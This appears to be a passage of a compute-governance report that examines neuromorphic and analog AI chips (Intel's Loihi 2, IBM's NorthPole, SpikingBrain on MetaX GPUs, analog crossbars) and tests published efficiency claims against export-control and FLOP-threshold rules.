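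These measurements exclude the work of turning video into features. If that took 10 millijoules per frame in both cases, the totals would be about 10 millijoules with Loihi 2 and 27 with the Jetson, and the advantage would shrink from 341 times to less than three. A chip that learns efficiently may therefore save little energy overall if a GPU still has to prepare its input.

None of these experiments comes close to training a frontier model, so for now a developer would still have to train any capable model for Loihi 2 on GPUs or similar chips.

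### Equations with mostly zeros

Scientific computing may suit these machines better than language does. To calculate how heat spreads through an object, for example, engineers divide it into small pieces and write an equation for each. Each piece directly affects only its neighbors, so most of the numbers in each equation are zero. With a million pieces and seven non-zero numbers per equation, the full table of numbers has a trillion entries, but only seven million are non-zero.

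In *Solving sparse finite element problems on neuromorphic hardware* (2025), Theilman and Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories describe a spiking network they built to solve such equations on Loihi 2. Groups of neurons represent points in the object, and the connections between them follow the non-zero entries. On the Poisson equation, a standard equation for problems such as steady heat flow, they reported useful accuracy and close to ideal scaling, meaning the calculation sped up almost in proportion to the number of cores. The scaling result compares the hardware only with itself, so it doesn't establish an advantage over a GPU. Sparxity also claims large gains for sparse equations on SpiNNaker2. Success with these equations would matter to scientists and weapons laboratories, but it wouldn't help anyone build a frontier language model.

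### NeuroBench and unlike comparisons

These results differ in their tasks, their units and the systems they are compared with. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) write in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that this was common before NeuroBench, a set of shared tests that a group of university and company laboratories proposed in 2023. One developer would report synaptic operations per second, another joules per answer and another spikes per neuron. Developers also chose tasks that favored their own designs and often confused gains from a new algorithm with gains from a new chip.

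NeuroBench provides common tasks and a common format for reporting accuracy, delay, power and energy per sample. Developers can test both spiking and conventional networks on neuromorphic chips, GPUs and ordinary processors. It includes published reference code so that others can repeat a test.

Separating the algorithm's effect from the chip's can change the conclusion considerably. Hajizada and colleagues also ran the non-spiking version of their algorithm on the Jetson and found that Loihi 2 mainly reduced energy use. Abreu and colleagues could not run their model on the Jetson because the model's software did not support that hardware. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from Loihi 2 and how much from a model designed to need less computation.

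### When spikes save energy

A spiking network may need several time steps to process one input, and every spike makes the chip read weights again. Suppose the network takes six steps. If its neurons fire in half of them on average, the chip reads each weight an average of three times, compared with once for a conventional network. If every use of a weight took the same energy in both networks, the spiking network would save energy only if its neurons fired in fewer than one step in six, or about 17% of the time.

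*Reconsidering the energy efficiency of spiking neural networks* (Yan, Bai and Wong, 2024) sets a stricter condition for saving energy because it includes the energy for moving data and using memory, which many earlier comparisons had left out. The paper calculates that a spiking version of the image classifier VGG16, run for six time steps, saves energy on most chip designs only if more than 93% of its neurons are silent at each step. This means an average of fewer than 0.42 spikes per neuron for each image.

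The paper then describes a network trained to fire less often. The network classified 94% of the images in a standard test correctly and used a calculated 69% of the energy of a well-optimized conventional network. That 31% saving is much smaller than the factors of 100 or more claimed in some publicity for neuromorphic chips. The paper's energy figures come from formulas, not from measurements on a chip.

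Supporters of neuromorphic chips can reply that newer designs don't rely on many repeated spikes. A sigma-delta neuron can send a whole number in one spike, and Intel's simulations suggested that this made conventional deep networks more than ten times as fast and energy-efficient on Loihi 2 as spike-counting networks on the first Loihi. Sensor data also suits these chips better than single images do, because often nothing changes from one moment to the next. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a different chip that ignores routine signals and responds to unexpected ones. Its designers report that, in simulated tests on heart recordings, it detected irregular beats with 98% accuracy and twice as fast as conventional AI systems.

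The condition also applies only to savings from spikes. In the object-recognition experiment, Loihi 2 performed more operations per step than the Jetson did running the non-spiking version of the algorithm, yet it used far less energy because it drew so little power. A low spike rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an efficient chip. A frontier language model, which processes dense streams of text for many users, gives neurons fewer chances to stay inactive than a heart monitor does.

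### Who can make these chips, and Intel's plans

Loihi 2 still depends on EUV lithography, the main choke point in chip manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Reveals 4nm Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Research Chip* notes that Intel made it on a pre-production version of its Intel 4 process, which uses EUV. The chip does avoid high-bandwidth memory, but it holds at most about 17 million 8-bit weights, and WikiChip's *Loihi 2* gives its area as 31 square millimetres. A model with a trillion weights would need some 60,000 chips, covering 1.8 million square millimetres. Thirteen H100s could hold the same weights, and their processor dies cover about 10,600 square millimetres. A developer who used Loihi 2 to avoid high-bandwidth memory would therefore need about 175 times as much advanced logic silicon.

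SpiNNaker2 and Darwin 3 are easier to make. Their 22-nanometre processes are only slightly more advanced than a mature node, and neither chip needs EUV or high-bandwidth memory, so a government could not rely on those choke points to limit them. They are limited now because no one has shown that they can train or run a frontier model at a competitive speed.

Intel's program is still research. Intel calls Hala Point a prototype and gives members of its research community access to Loihi 2 through remote systems and loans. In mid-2026, Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still presented Loihi 2 and Hala Point as its current hardware. Outside groups also still use the chip. For example, *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) used a single chip to test a method for describing images with few active neurons.

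A successor may take a long time. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new kind of chip modelled on the brain. Tan cited the brain's 20-watt power use as the benchmark, but said only that the design might be neuromorphic.

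## IBM's NorthPole and the claim of 70 times the efficiency of a GPU

NorthPole, a research chip from IBM, runs larger language models than the one described for Loihi 2. In 2024, IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards generated 28,356 tokens a second from a model with 3 billion weights. By IBM's calculation, they produced 72.7 times as many tokens per second per watt as an Nvidia H100. Kashif and colleagues use this result to argue that brain-inspired chips can escape rules based on FLOP. But in that comparison, NorthPole was serving 28 users at once and the H100 only one. With equal numbers of users, NorthPole's advantage appears to be roughly three to nine times, based on IBM's data. NorthPole also cannot train models.

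### How NorthPole works

IBM introduced the chip in a 2023 *Science* paper, *Neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time*. It has 256 identical cores on about 800 square millimetres of silicon, and the American company GlobalFoundries makes it on a 12-nanometre process. Each core multiplies and adds whole numbers, and it works faster when the numbers are shorter. It performs 2,048 operations per clock cycle at 8 bits, 4,096 at 4 bits and 8,192 at 2 bits. The clock runs at 400 megahertz, according to Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*. At that speed, the whole chip can do about 2×10^14 8-bit operations a second, a tenth of what an H100 can do.

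NorthPole's strength is its memory. The cores hold 192 megabytes in total, another 32 megabytes hold inputs and outputs, and the chip has no external memory. Together the cores can read 13 trillion bytes a second, about four times what an H100 can read from its high-bandwidth memory. The chip stores each weight only once, and an internal network sends the weights to the cores that use them as each layer runs.

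Before using NorthPole, its owner loads the weights and a fixed schedule of instructions. After that, the chip accepts only three commands: write an input, run the network and read the output. The schedule never branches based on the data, so every run follows the same steps in the same order. The chip doesn't use spikes and has no circuits for learning.

In *NorthPole* (2023), project leader Dharmendra Modha lists the features his team took from the brain, including repeated modules, low precision, and memory close to computation. But in *PNAS* (2025), he said the team is "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the design. The Next Platform, a trade publication, thought the chip had more in common with those of Graphcore, SambaNova and Cerebras, which make AI processors without claiming to copy the brain. For compute governance, NorthPole is best treated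 as an ordinary digital AI chip with an unusual amount of local memory.

In the *Science* paper's image-recognition tests, NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made on a similar 12-nanometre process. Its advantage over the newer H100 was only about fivefold.

### The language-model test

In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (2024), Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues took the design of an IBM coding model with 8 billion weights and cut it from 36 layers to 14 so that it would fit in one server. Each of the 14 layers had its own card, and the output layer took up two more.

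The cards worked like an assembly line. The team divided 28 users into 14 pairs, and while one card processed one pair's text, the next processed another's. The cards were rarely idle because there were almost as many pairs as stages in the line. Only a short list of numbers passed from card to card, so an ordinary server connection was fast enough. Each user received a token every 0.99 milliseconds, and the cards drew 42 watts each, or 672 watts in total.

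Using 4-bit numbers reduced accuracy only slightly. The model was given ten attempts at each problem in a Python programming test, and it solved 29.2% of them on NorthPole and 30.0% in its original 16-bit form on a GPU. Both scores are low because the team cut training short to concentrate on the hardware.

### Where the 72.7 comes from

Appuswamy and colleagues ran the same model on several GPUs with different numbers of users. The H100 that served one user produced 406 tokens a second, and dividing by 700 watts gives 0.58. Each NorthPole card produced 1,772 tokens a second on 42 watts, which gives 42.2. The ratio of the two is 72.7. Other results from the same test give very different ratios:

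| Hardware | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 0.99 | 42.2 | |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
| A100, an older Nvidia chip | 64 | 20.1 | 7.98 | 5.3 times |
| L4, a small Nvidia card | 64 | 46.3 | 19.2 | 2.2 times |

IBM chose the one-user result because it was comparing NorthPole with the fastest response any of the GPUs could give. A GPU is more efficient when it serves more people, but each person then waits longer for a token. The 72.7 figure is therefore fair for a customer who needs a token every 2.5 milliseconds. Few people reading the output need that speed, since even with 16 users the H100 gave each of them about 200 tokens a second. Software agents that work through long tasks can benefit from it.

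IBM did not test an H100 with 28 users, but its other results put NorthPole's advantage in that case between five and 8.8 times. If the H100 had kept its 16-user response time while serving 28, it would have reached 8.4 tokens per second per watt, and the advantage would have been five times. If the extra users had added nothing to the H100's output, the advantage would have stayed at 8.8 times.

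If each system served only one user, NorthPole would produce about 1,000 tokens a second, because each token has to pass through all the cards before the next can start. At 672 watts, that is 1.5 tokens per second per watt, 2.6 times the H100's figure. NorthPole might do somewhat better, because it would probably draw less power with most of its cards waiting.

The power figures for the GPUs are rough too. IBM could not measure the GPUs' power at each number of users, so it used a single figure for each card. For the H100 it used the maximum rating of 700 watts, but a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory draws less. Appuswamy and colleagues accept that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. The GPUs also computed with 16-bit activations while NorthPole used 4-bit ones, because the team knew of no GPU software that could compute with 4-bit activations.

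A fair test would run the same model on NorthPole and on a current GPU with current software, using the same precision, number of users and limit on response time. It would measure the power of the whole server in each case.

### How NorthPole compares with GPUs in 2026

Newer results are easier to compare using energy per token. In the 2024 test, NorthPole used 24 millijoules per token, counting only the cards. By the same calculation, the H100 used 209 millijoules with 16 users, and the L4 used 52 millijoules with 64 users.

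Recent estimates of GPU energy use vary widely. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 374 millijoules per output token for a model with 120 billion weights. Its estimates rise in proportion to model size, which implies about 9 millijoules for 3 billion weights, but its formula counts only arithmetic and ignores differences in memory use. *Position* (2026) gives 3 to 4 joules for models with about 65 billion weights, which would mean 140 to 185 millijoules for 3 billion if scaled the same way. It warns that its sources differ in their software, the number of users served together and the equipment they count. Depending on which estimate is right, NorthPole's 2024 result is anywhere from 2.5 times worse than a GPU to eight times better.

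Both kinds of chip could still improve a great deal. *Exstill* (2026) calculates that a chip using 8-bit arithmetic needs at least 0.89 millijoules per token for a model with 1.7 billion weights. For a model with 3 billion weights, that minimum scales to about 1.6 millijoules, a fifteenth of what NorthPole used.

IBM has since measured a complete system. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion weights on 84 cards in six servers. It generated 10,341 tokens a second on 10 kilowatts, or about 970 millijoules per token. That is 40 times the energy per token measured in 2024, though the model is less than three times the size.

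This figure differs partly because it includes the servers. A card typically draws less than 55 watts, so the cards account for less than half of the 10 kilowatts. The assembly line was also much emptier, with 81 stages but still only 28 users, because the chips had no room to store more conversations. Only about a third of the stages could be generating tokens at any moment.

The complete system used roughly a quarter to a third as much energy per token as the GPUs in *Position*, while running a model an eighth of the size. But it responded far faster, producing a token every 2.8 milliseconds, whereas the GPU figures assume one every 100 milliseconds.

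A full rack's specifications help explain these results. DeBole and colleagues fitted 288 cards into one rack that draws about 30 kilowatts. It matches the peak 8-bit arithmetic rate of 30 H100s, which would draw 37.5 kilowatts, so the two chips are almost equally efficient at arithmetic. But the rack can read its memory faster than a thousand H100s combined. NorthPole therefore does best with few users, when memory speed matters most, and loses much of its advantage with many.

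### Does NorthPole escape rules based on FLOP?

Kashif and colleagues describe NorthPole as event-driven, meaning it computes only when a signal arrives. They say such chips have no direct equivalent of a FLOP, and estimate that NorthPole performs about a hundredth of the operations an H100 needs for similar accuracy. They conclude that rules based on FLOP do not capture its efficiency.

NorthPole follows a clock and a fixed schedule, so its operations are easy to count. A model with 3 billion weights needs about 6 billion operations per token, two for each weight, whether it runs on NorthPole or an H100. IBM publishes the peak rate of its rack, 115×10^15 operations a second at 4 bits. Most of NorthPole's operations are integer rather than floating-point, which could matter if a law counted only floating-point operations, but GPUs perform integer operations too.

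A training-compute threshold counts operations, not the energy they use, so it ignores the efficiency of both NorthPole and GPUs. It also applies to training, which IBM did before putting the model on the chip. The team trained the model on a trillion tokens at 16-bit precision. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about 1.8×10^22 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. The model falls below the threshold because it is small. The rule would still cover a model trained above the threshold and then run on NorthPole.

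Kashif and colleagues also cite the NorthPole test to support their claim that neuromorphic systems learn continuously from new inputs, but NorthPole can't learn this way. The concern applies better to Loihi 2, which has circuits for learning.

### What a trillion weights would take

NorthPole poses a more serious problem for controls on manufacturing. Its 12-nanometre process does not need EUV, and China's older lithography machines already print more advanced chips. NorthPole also uses no high-bandwidth memory, and each chip falls below the main performance threshold in the US export rule.

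A trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill about 2,600 NorthPole chips at 192 megabytes each. At 42 watts per chip, they would draw about 110 kilowatts. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024) gives the chip's dimensions as 25 by 31.8 millimetres, so about 65 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Forty wafers would be enough if every chip worked, or 80 if half did. A large chip factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month.

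This is a minimum, because it leaves no room for the users' conversations. A model has to keep stored values for every token it has read, and on NorthPole these share the same memory as the weights. The numbers of cards that DeBole and colleagues give for real models show how much space this takes:

| Weights in the model | NorthPole cards | Weights per card | Cards for a trillion weights at this rate |
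|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 188 million | 5,300 |
| 8 billion | 84 | 95 million | 10,500 |
| 20 billion | 104 | 192 million | 5,200 |
| 120 billion | 440 | 273 million | 3,700 |

The complete 8-billion-weight system drew about 119 watts per card. On that basis, a trillion weights would need 440 kilowatts to 1.25 megawatts, four to eleven times the simple estimate. The number of wafers would rise to between 56 and 162, again assuming every chip worked.

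These are still small numbers for a government or a large company. The smallest version would fill 13 racks and weigh a little over nine tonnes. A large cargo plane could carry these racks, but they would run only one fast copy of a model and could not replace a building of servers that serves millions of people. Defense One (2023) made a larger claim when the chip came out, writing that a service like ChatGPT, which had needed a massive building of servers, could now fit "in the back of a plane".

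GPUs are far more compact. Seven H100s could hold the same 500 gigabytes and would draw about 9 kilowatts, although they would read the weights much more slowly. Even the smallest NorthPole version would use about 500 times as much silicon, so anyone who can buy or smuggle a few GPUs would have little reason to build one.

NorthPole also handles long texts poorly. The 84-card system can serve 28 users with 2,048 tokens each or 14 users with 4,096, so it holds about 57,000 tokens. A single long report or a moderately large computer program could fill it. Adding cards would help, but would also require more power and silicon.

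NorthPole therefore shows that someone without EUV or high-bandwidth memory could run a large model, though they would need a lot of silicon and the length of the model's input would be limited. Governments could not rely on restricting those two technologies to prevent this.

### Why the results do not extend to training

Training needs much more memory than inference. Besides the weights, the computer must store a gradient for each weight and running averages used to update it. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for a finished 4-bit model. Training a model with a trillion weights this way would take about 16 trillion bytes, or the memory of more than 80,000 NorthPole chips, plus memory for the activations.

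The chip's arithmetic is also unsuitable for training, which makes many tiny changes to the weights. Short whole numbers would round most of these changes away. NorthPole's designers left out the high-precision circuits that training needs, which is part of how they saved space and energy. A 12-nanometre chip built for training would need those circuits, far more memory and faster links between chips. NorthPole's results don't show how efficient such a chip would be.

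IBM still needed GPUs to prepare its models for NorthPole. DeBole and colleagues spent up to two weeks on eight H100s retraining the 8-billion-weight model to work with numbers of fewer bits. The retrained model matched the original's average score on 19 tests.

NorthPole might help with one part of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model generates many attempts at a task and the developer then adjusts the model's weights to favor the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, so NorthPole could do that while GPUs updated the weights. IBM's papers report no tests of this, and the developer would have to convert the weights to low-precision numbers and reload them after each update.

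### Reading a model on NorthPole

NorthPole would cause interpretability researchers few problems. The owner loads the weights from a file and the chip never changes them, so the file remains an exact record of the model. The chip also runs on a fixed schedule, so it should give the same output every time for the same input.

Activations are somewhat harder to reach, because the chip outputs only the final result of the part of the network it holds. But in the 2024 test each card held a single layer, so every layer's output passed over a connection to the next card. In the larger system, ordinary software on the servers handles the activations each time they move between servers, and a researcher could record or change them there. To see inside a layer, it would be simpler to run a copy of the network on a GPU with the same weights and rounding.

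### IBM's plans

IBM is aiming NorthPole at business users rather than frontier AI. In 2023, TweakTown's *IBM unveils NorthPole AI chip is 4000x faster than TrueNorth* quoted Modha saying, "We can't run GPT-4 on this", but he added that the chip could serve many of the models companies need. DeBole and colleagues called their 2025 rack a research prototype, but they had connected it to watsonx, IBM's AI platform for businesses. They planned to keep running IBM's Granite models, whose newest family then ranged from 350 million to 32 billion weights.

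The project has depended heavily on military money, receiving more than $225 million from US defense agencies since 2008. In *False Positives and False Negatives*, an August 2026 post on the same blog as Modha (2026), the project's leader announced that he was the founder and chief executive of a start-up but did not say what it would make.

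## SpikingBrain, a spiking language model trained on Chinese GPUs

SpikingBrain is a family of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its developers have run it only on GPUs and an ordinary PC processor. They trained the first models on hundreds of GPUs from MetaX, a Shanghai company, rather than Nvidia GPUs. Dou (2025), in *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*, reported that the design could make reasoning more energy-efficient than it is in mainstream systems.

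The team began with a model that Alibaba had already trained, and MetaX's chips are conventional GPUs. The spikes did not make the models faster on those chips. The story is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that brain-inspired AI gave China a way around US chip controls.

### Converting an existing model

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng et al., 2025) describes two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Both began as Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens. The team kept most of its weights but replaced most of its attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones.

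With ordinary attention, a text twice as long has about four times as many pairs of tokens to compare. SpikingBrain-7B uses two cheaper kinds of attention in alternate layers. Windowed attention compares each token only with roughly the last 4,000. Linear attention, like the language model on Loihi 2, updates a fixed set of numbers with each token, in this case a table:

table(new) = g × table(old) + k × v

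Here v holds information about the token, k acts as a label for finding it later, and g sets how much of the old table to keep. The work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, but a fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a long document.

Ordinary, windowed and linear attention all use the same kinds of label and content, so the team could reuse the Qwen2.5 weights that produce them. It then trained the model on about 150 billion more tokens, starting with passages of 8,000 tokens and ending with passages of 128,000.

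The 76-billion-weight model keeps ordinary attention in four of its 28 layers. To make the model larger, the team made 17 copies of most of the blocks that process each token separately. The copies started out identical and became different during training. Each token passes through one copy that is always active and one that the model selects from the other 16, so each token uses only 12 billion weights.

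Converting the smaller model took about 6×10^21 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Training Qwen2.5-7B took about 7.6×10^23 FLOP, more than 100 times as much.

### Turning an activation into spikes

The team can add the spikes after training. Adding them to SpikingBrain-7B takes about an hour and a half on one GPU. Suppose the activations entering a layer have an average absolute value of 0.6, and one of them is 1.03.

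1. The method divides the average by a setting, normally 3, to get a threshold of 0.2.
2. It divides the activation by the threshold, which gives 5.15, and rounds the result to a spike count of 5.
3. It writes 5 in binary, as 101, and assigns each digit to a time step, smallest first. The neuron fires at step one, where a spike is worth 1, stays silent at step two, and fires at step three, where a spike is worth 4.
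4. If the connection has a weight of 7, the chip adds 7 at step one and 28 at step three. It multiplies the total of 35 by the threshold and gets 7.0. The exact answer is 7.21.

An activation of −0.35 becomes −2, which takes one negative spike at step two. An activation of 0.08 rounds to zero and produces no spikes, so a suitable chip could skip its weights.

This neuron is much simpler than the leaky one described earlier because it has no leak and carries no voltage over from one token to the next. Its spikes are the binary digits of a rounded number, and engineers already round activations to make ordinary models cheaper to run. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, the paper on the team's newer model, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) accept that the whole numbers and the spikes are mathematically equivalent. On a GPU, the software skips the spikes and multiplies directly by the whole number, such as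 5, so researchers can save these values like any other activations.

Raising the threshold produces fewer spikes but loses more information. With the setting at 2, which gives a higher threshold than 4, 73% of the time slots in SpikingBrain-7B were silent and the model averaged 67.4% on seven tests. With the setting at 4, 66% were silent and it averaged 69.4%. Without spikes, it averaged 70.0%.

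### Scores against the source models

SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. It was level with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. It trailed Qwen2.5-7B by about ten points or more on two Chinese knowledge tests, but by less than two on tests of common sense and school science. The larger SpikingBrain model came closer, with 73.6% on MMLU, but still scored slightly below Qwen2.5-7B on all five tests despite having ten times as many weights.

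The team measured these scores without spikes. Adding spikes and rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered the average by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. Following instructions was a bigger weakness. After further training as chatbots, the models scored 42.7% and 49.7% on a test of this skill, while Qwen2.5 scored 73.2%.

SpikingBrain2.0, from April 2026, has 5 billion weights. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues converted it from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B using only 14 billion tokens. They say it kept more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's performance, because it averaged 66.3% on eight tests and Qwen's base version averaged 69.6%. But they had started from a version trained to follow instructions, which averaged 74.1%, and SpikingBrain2.0 kept about 89% of that version's performance.

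The difference was larger on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, SpikingBrain2.0's reasoning version solved 23% of the problems. Training it to imitate a stronger Qwen model raised this to 43%, but that Qwen model solved 73%.

SpikingBrain2.0 therefore does not match the small 2025 model it came from, and the best Chinese open models of late 2026 are far more capable than either.

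### The speed comes from the attention

SpikingBrain's best-known result is its speed on long prompts. On a prompt of one million tokens, SpikingBrain-7B produced its first token in 1.05 seconds, while Qwen2.5-7B took 27.9 seconds, or 26.5 times as long. The team measured this on 32 Nvidia H100s, not on MetaX chips. The two models also used different methods to pass data between GPUs, which may explain part of the difference. The more widely quoted speedup of over 100 times at 4 million tokens is an extrapolation, because the team could not run Qwen2.5 on a prompt that long.

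On a single MetaX GPU, SpikingBrain-7B took 12.0 seconds to process 128,000 input tokens and generate 128, compared with 45.1 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral 7B, which uses windowed attention and no spikes, took 11.9 seconds.

To separate the effects of attention and spikes, Pan, Feng and colleagues converted a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, in several ways, using the same amount of training data each time:

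| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Seconds to first token, 128,000-token prompt | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.6 | 61.8% |
| Spikes only | 12.6 | 61.2% |
| New attention only | 4.7 | 56.1% |
| Both | 4.7 | 54.9% |

The new attention mechanism accounts for all of the speedup and most of the lost accuracy. Spikes reduce accuracy only slightly, but they don't make the model run faster on a GPU, because the GPU does the same calculation with or without them.

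A fast answer to a long prompt is useful only if the model can find what it needs in the text. On RULER, which tests this with texts of 32,000 tokens, SpikingBrain-7B scored 17.2%, compared with 85.6% for the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B. SpikingBrain-7B was also never trained on passages longer than 128,000 tokens, and its times at 1 million and 4 million tokens don't measure the quality of its answers.

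SpikingBrain2.0 sacrifices some speed for better recall of earlier text. Its last layer uses ordinary attention, and nine other layers select the most relevant blocks of earlier text and attend only to those. Its RULER score rose to 50.9%. With a prompt of 4 million tokens, it produced its first token in 46 seconds, compared with 470 for Qwen3-4B, and this time the team measured both. The speed advantage applies mainly to reading the prompt. After a prompt of 128,000 tokens, SpikingBrain2.0 took 9.0 milliseconds to generate each further token, compared with 6.3 for Qwen3-4B.

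Other developers can get this kind of speedup without spikes. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues cite work on similar mixtures of attention by the teams that built several large Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi.

### Energy savings on chips that do not exist

The team has no measurements of SpikingBrain on a neuromorphic chip. For the first models, it estimated their energy use from published figures for 45-nanometre circuits. Multiplying and adding two 16-bit numbers takes about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), doing the same with 8-bit numbers takes 0.23, and adding one 8-bit weight takes 0.03. SpikingBrain-7B averages 1.13 spikes per activation, so the estimate is 1.13 × 0.03, or 0.034 picojoules, about 44 times less than 16-bit arithmetic.

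A factor of 6.5 comes from changing to 8-bit numbers, which ordinary chips can do too. The spikes would account for the remaining factor of about seven, which applies only to the arithmetic. Moving the weights often takes more energy than the arithmetic, and the spikes save much less of it. Pan, Feng and colleagues report that 69% of the time slots are silent, but a chip needs the weight if there is a spike in any slot. Only 18.4% of activations produce no spikes, so a chip could avoid fewer than a fifth of its weight reads. It would probably avoid fewer still, since memory delivers weights in blocks that mix needed and unneeded ones. The researchers acknowledge this problem in the paper's appendix and add that the estimate leaves out the energy used by the chip's control circuits.

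For SpikingBrain2.0, the team designed a small 28-nanometre circuit and simulated it with real data from the model. The spiking circuit took up 71% less area than the team's own 8-bit design and drew 317 milliwatts instead of 593 at the same clock speed. This is better evidence than the earlier estimate, but it comes from a simulation of only one part of a chip.

It also compares power without comparing how long each circuit takes. The spiking circuit processes the seven digits of each activation one after another. If the ordinary circuit handles the same number of activations at once and needs only one step for each, the spiking circuit takes seven times as long and uses about 3.7 times as much energy for the same calculation, despite drawing less power. The team would need to publish the energy per calculation to settle this.

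SpikingBrain2.0 also fires more than twice as often as SpikingBrain-7B, averaging about 2.5 spikes per activation (36% of seven slots). By the team's earlier formula, this would reduce the saving over 8-bit arithmetic from about sevenfold to threefold.

### How MetaX replaced Nvidia

The team used MetaX's C550 in place of Nvidia's chips. The C550 is a conventional GPU with 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The team's training figures imply a peak of about 3×10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, close to that of Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and about a third of an H100's. The C550 ran SpikingBrain-7B at 77% to 93% of the A100's speed. Training ran on the cluster for more than two weeks without interruption.

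If anything, the brain-inspired parts made the move to MetaX GPUs harder. The team had to adapt the software for linear attention. Even then, linear attention ran 24% to 55% slower than on an A100, while the ordinary feed-forward layers ran about 6% faster.

MetaX was also exposed to the usual choke points, because it designs its chips but relies on outside foundries to make them. Taipei Times (2025) quotes the company's warning to investors that trade restrictions on suppliers could seriously disrupt deliveries. According to Caixin's *China’s AI Chip Leaders Ride IPO Wave Amid Drive for Tech Self-Sufficiency* (2025), US sanctions in November 2024 had already halted production of the C500, a chip in the same series, at its original foundry. Huawei also relied on an outside foundry. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that TSMC had made most of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

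MetaX responded by developing a new GPU, the C600, with a domestic supply chain. The chip was in mass production by August 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *MetaX posts first-half profit while China's AI GPU rivals split*. The C600 still uses high-bandwidth memory, so in this case Chinese factories, rather than neuromorphic design, could weaken the controls.

MetaX was still producing GPUs on a small scale when the team trained its first models. Its draft share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), puts its total sales by March 2025 at just over 25,000 GPUs. If all of them had run at the rate the C550s achieved on SpikingBrain-7B, they would have needed almost ten years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Production has grown since, but Li (2026), in *Beyond H100*, argues that Chinese GPU makers now also need fast links between chips, better software and clusters that can train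 ever larger models.

### What an open model saves

Converting Alibaba's published Qwen2.5 weights into SpikingBrain-7B would take about 27,000 GPU-hours at the speed the team measured on MetaX chips. Training a model of the same size from scratch on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens would take 3.2 million GPU-hours, so the team saved more than 99% of that computing time by starting from Alibaba's weights. Five hundred MetaX C550s could still do the full training in about nine months, so MetaX hardware could have trained a small model from scratch.

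The SpikingBrain2.0 team used Nvidia A100s to convert the language model, which took 4,656 GPU-hours, or about six days on 32 chips. A cluster of that size fits in four servers, so an authority looking for large data centers would not notice it. Export controls on new chips cannot prevent this kind of work, because the source models' weights are already public and the chips are already in use. But training the source models still takes far more computing power, and SpikingBrain has so far performed worse than those models.

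## Analog memory chips from Peking University and IBM

NorthPole needs hundreds of times as much silicon as GPUs to hold a large model, partly because its local memory takes up so much room. Analog in-memory chips could be much denser. A single device can store several bits of a weight and also do the multiplication, so the weights don't have to move.

Peking University has made two of the boldest speed claims for analog memory chips, but neither of its chips runs language models. IBM has done much of the work on language models for analog hardware, nearly all of it in simulation. The largest analog chip discussed below holds 76 million weights, about a fifth as many as the language model on Loihi 2.

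### A crossbar with four devices

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Suppose it has two rows and two columns. The devices in the first column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, and those in the second have 20 and 5. The chip puts 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second. Ohm's law gives the current through each device, and Kirchhoff's current law gives the total in each column wire:

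Column 1: 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.0 microamps

Column 2: 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 microamps

The grid multiplies a matrix by a vector in one step. IBM's *Phase change memory based hardware accelerators for deep neural networks* describes a chip whose arrays have 512 rows and 512 columns, so each array can do 262,144 multiplications at once.

A conductance cannot be negative, so chips usually represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. To store −20, for example, the chip could set the "positive" device to 5 and the "negative" one to 25.

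Analog memory chips can use several kinds of device. Phase-change memory heats a material to switch it between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a glassy state, which conducts poorly. Resistive memory (RRAM) changes the conductance of a thin oxide layer. Flash memory, found in phones and memory cards, traps electric charge. All three keep their contents when the power is off.

### Converters, programming errors and drift

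The rest of the computer is digital, so a crossbar needs a digital-to-analog converter for its inputs and an analog-to-digital converter for its outputs. In the example, an output converter with steps of 1 microamp would read the first column correctly as 5, but it would have to round the second to 4 or 5. Each extra bit halves the step, but the converter's power use and chip area grow exponentially with precision. A whole array often has to share one converter range, so if a few outputs are large, the chip has to measure all the small ones coarsely.

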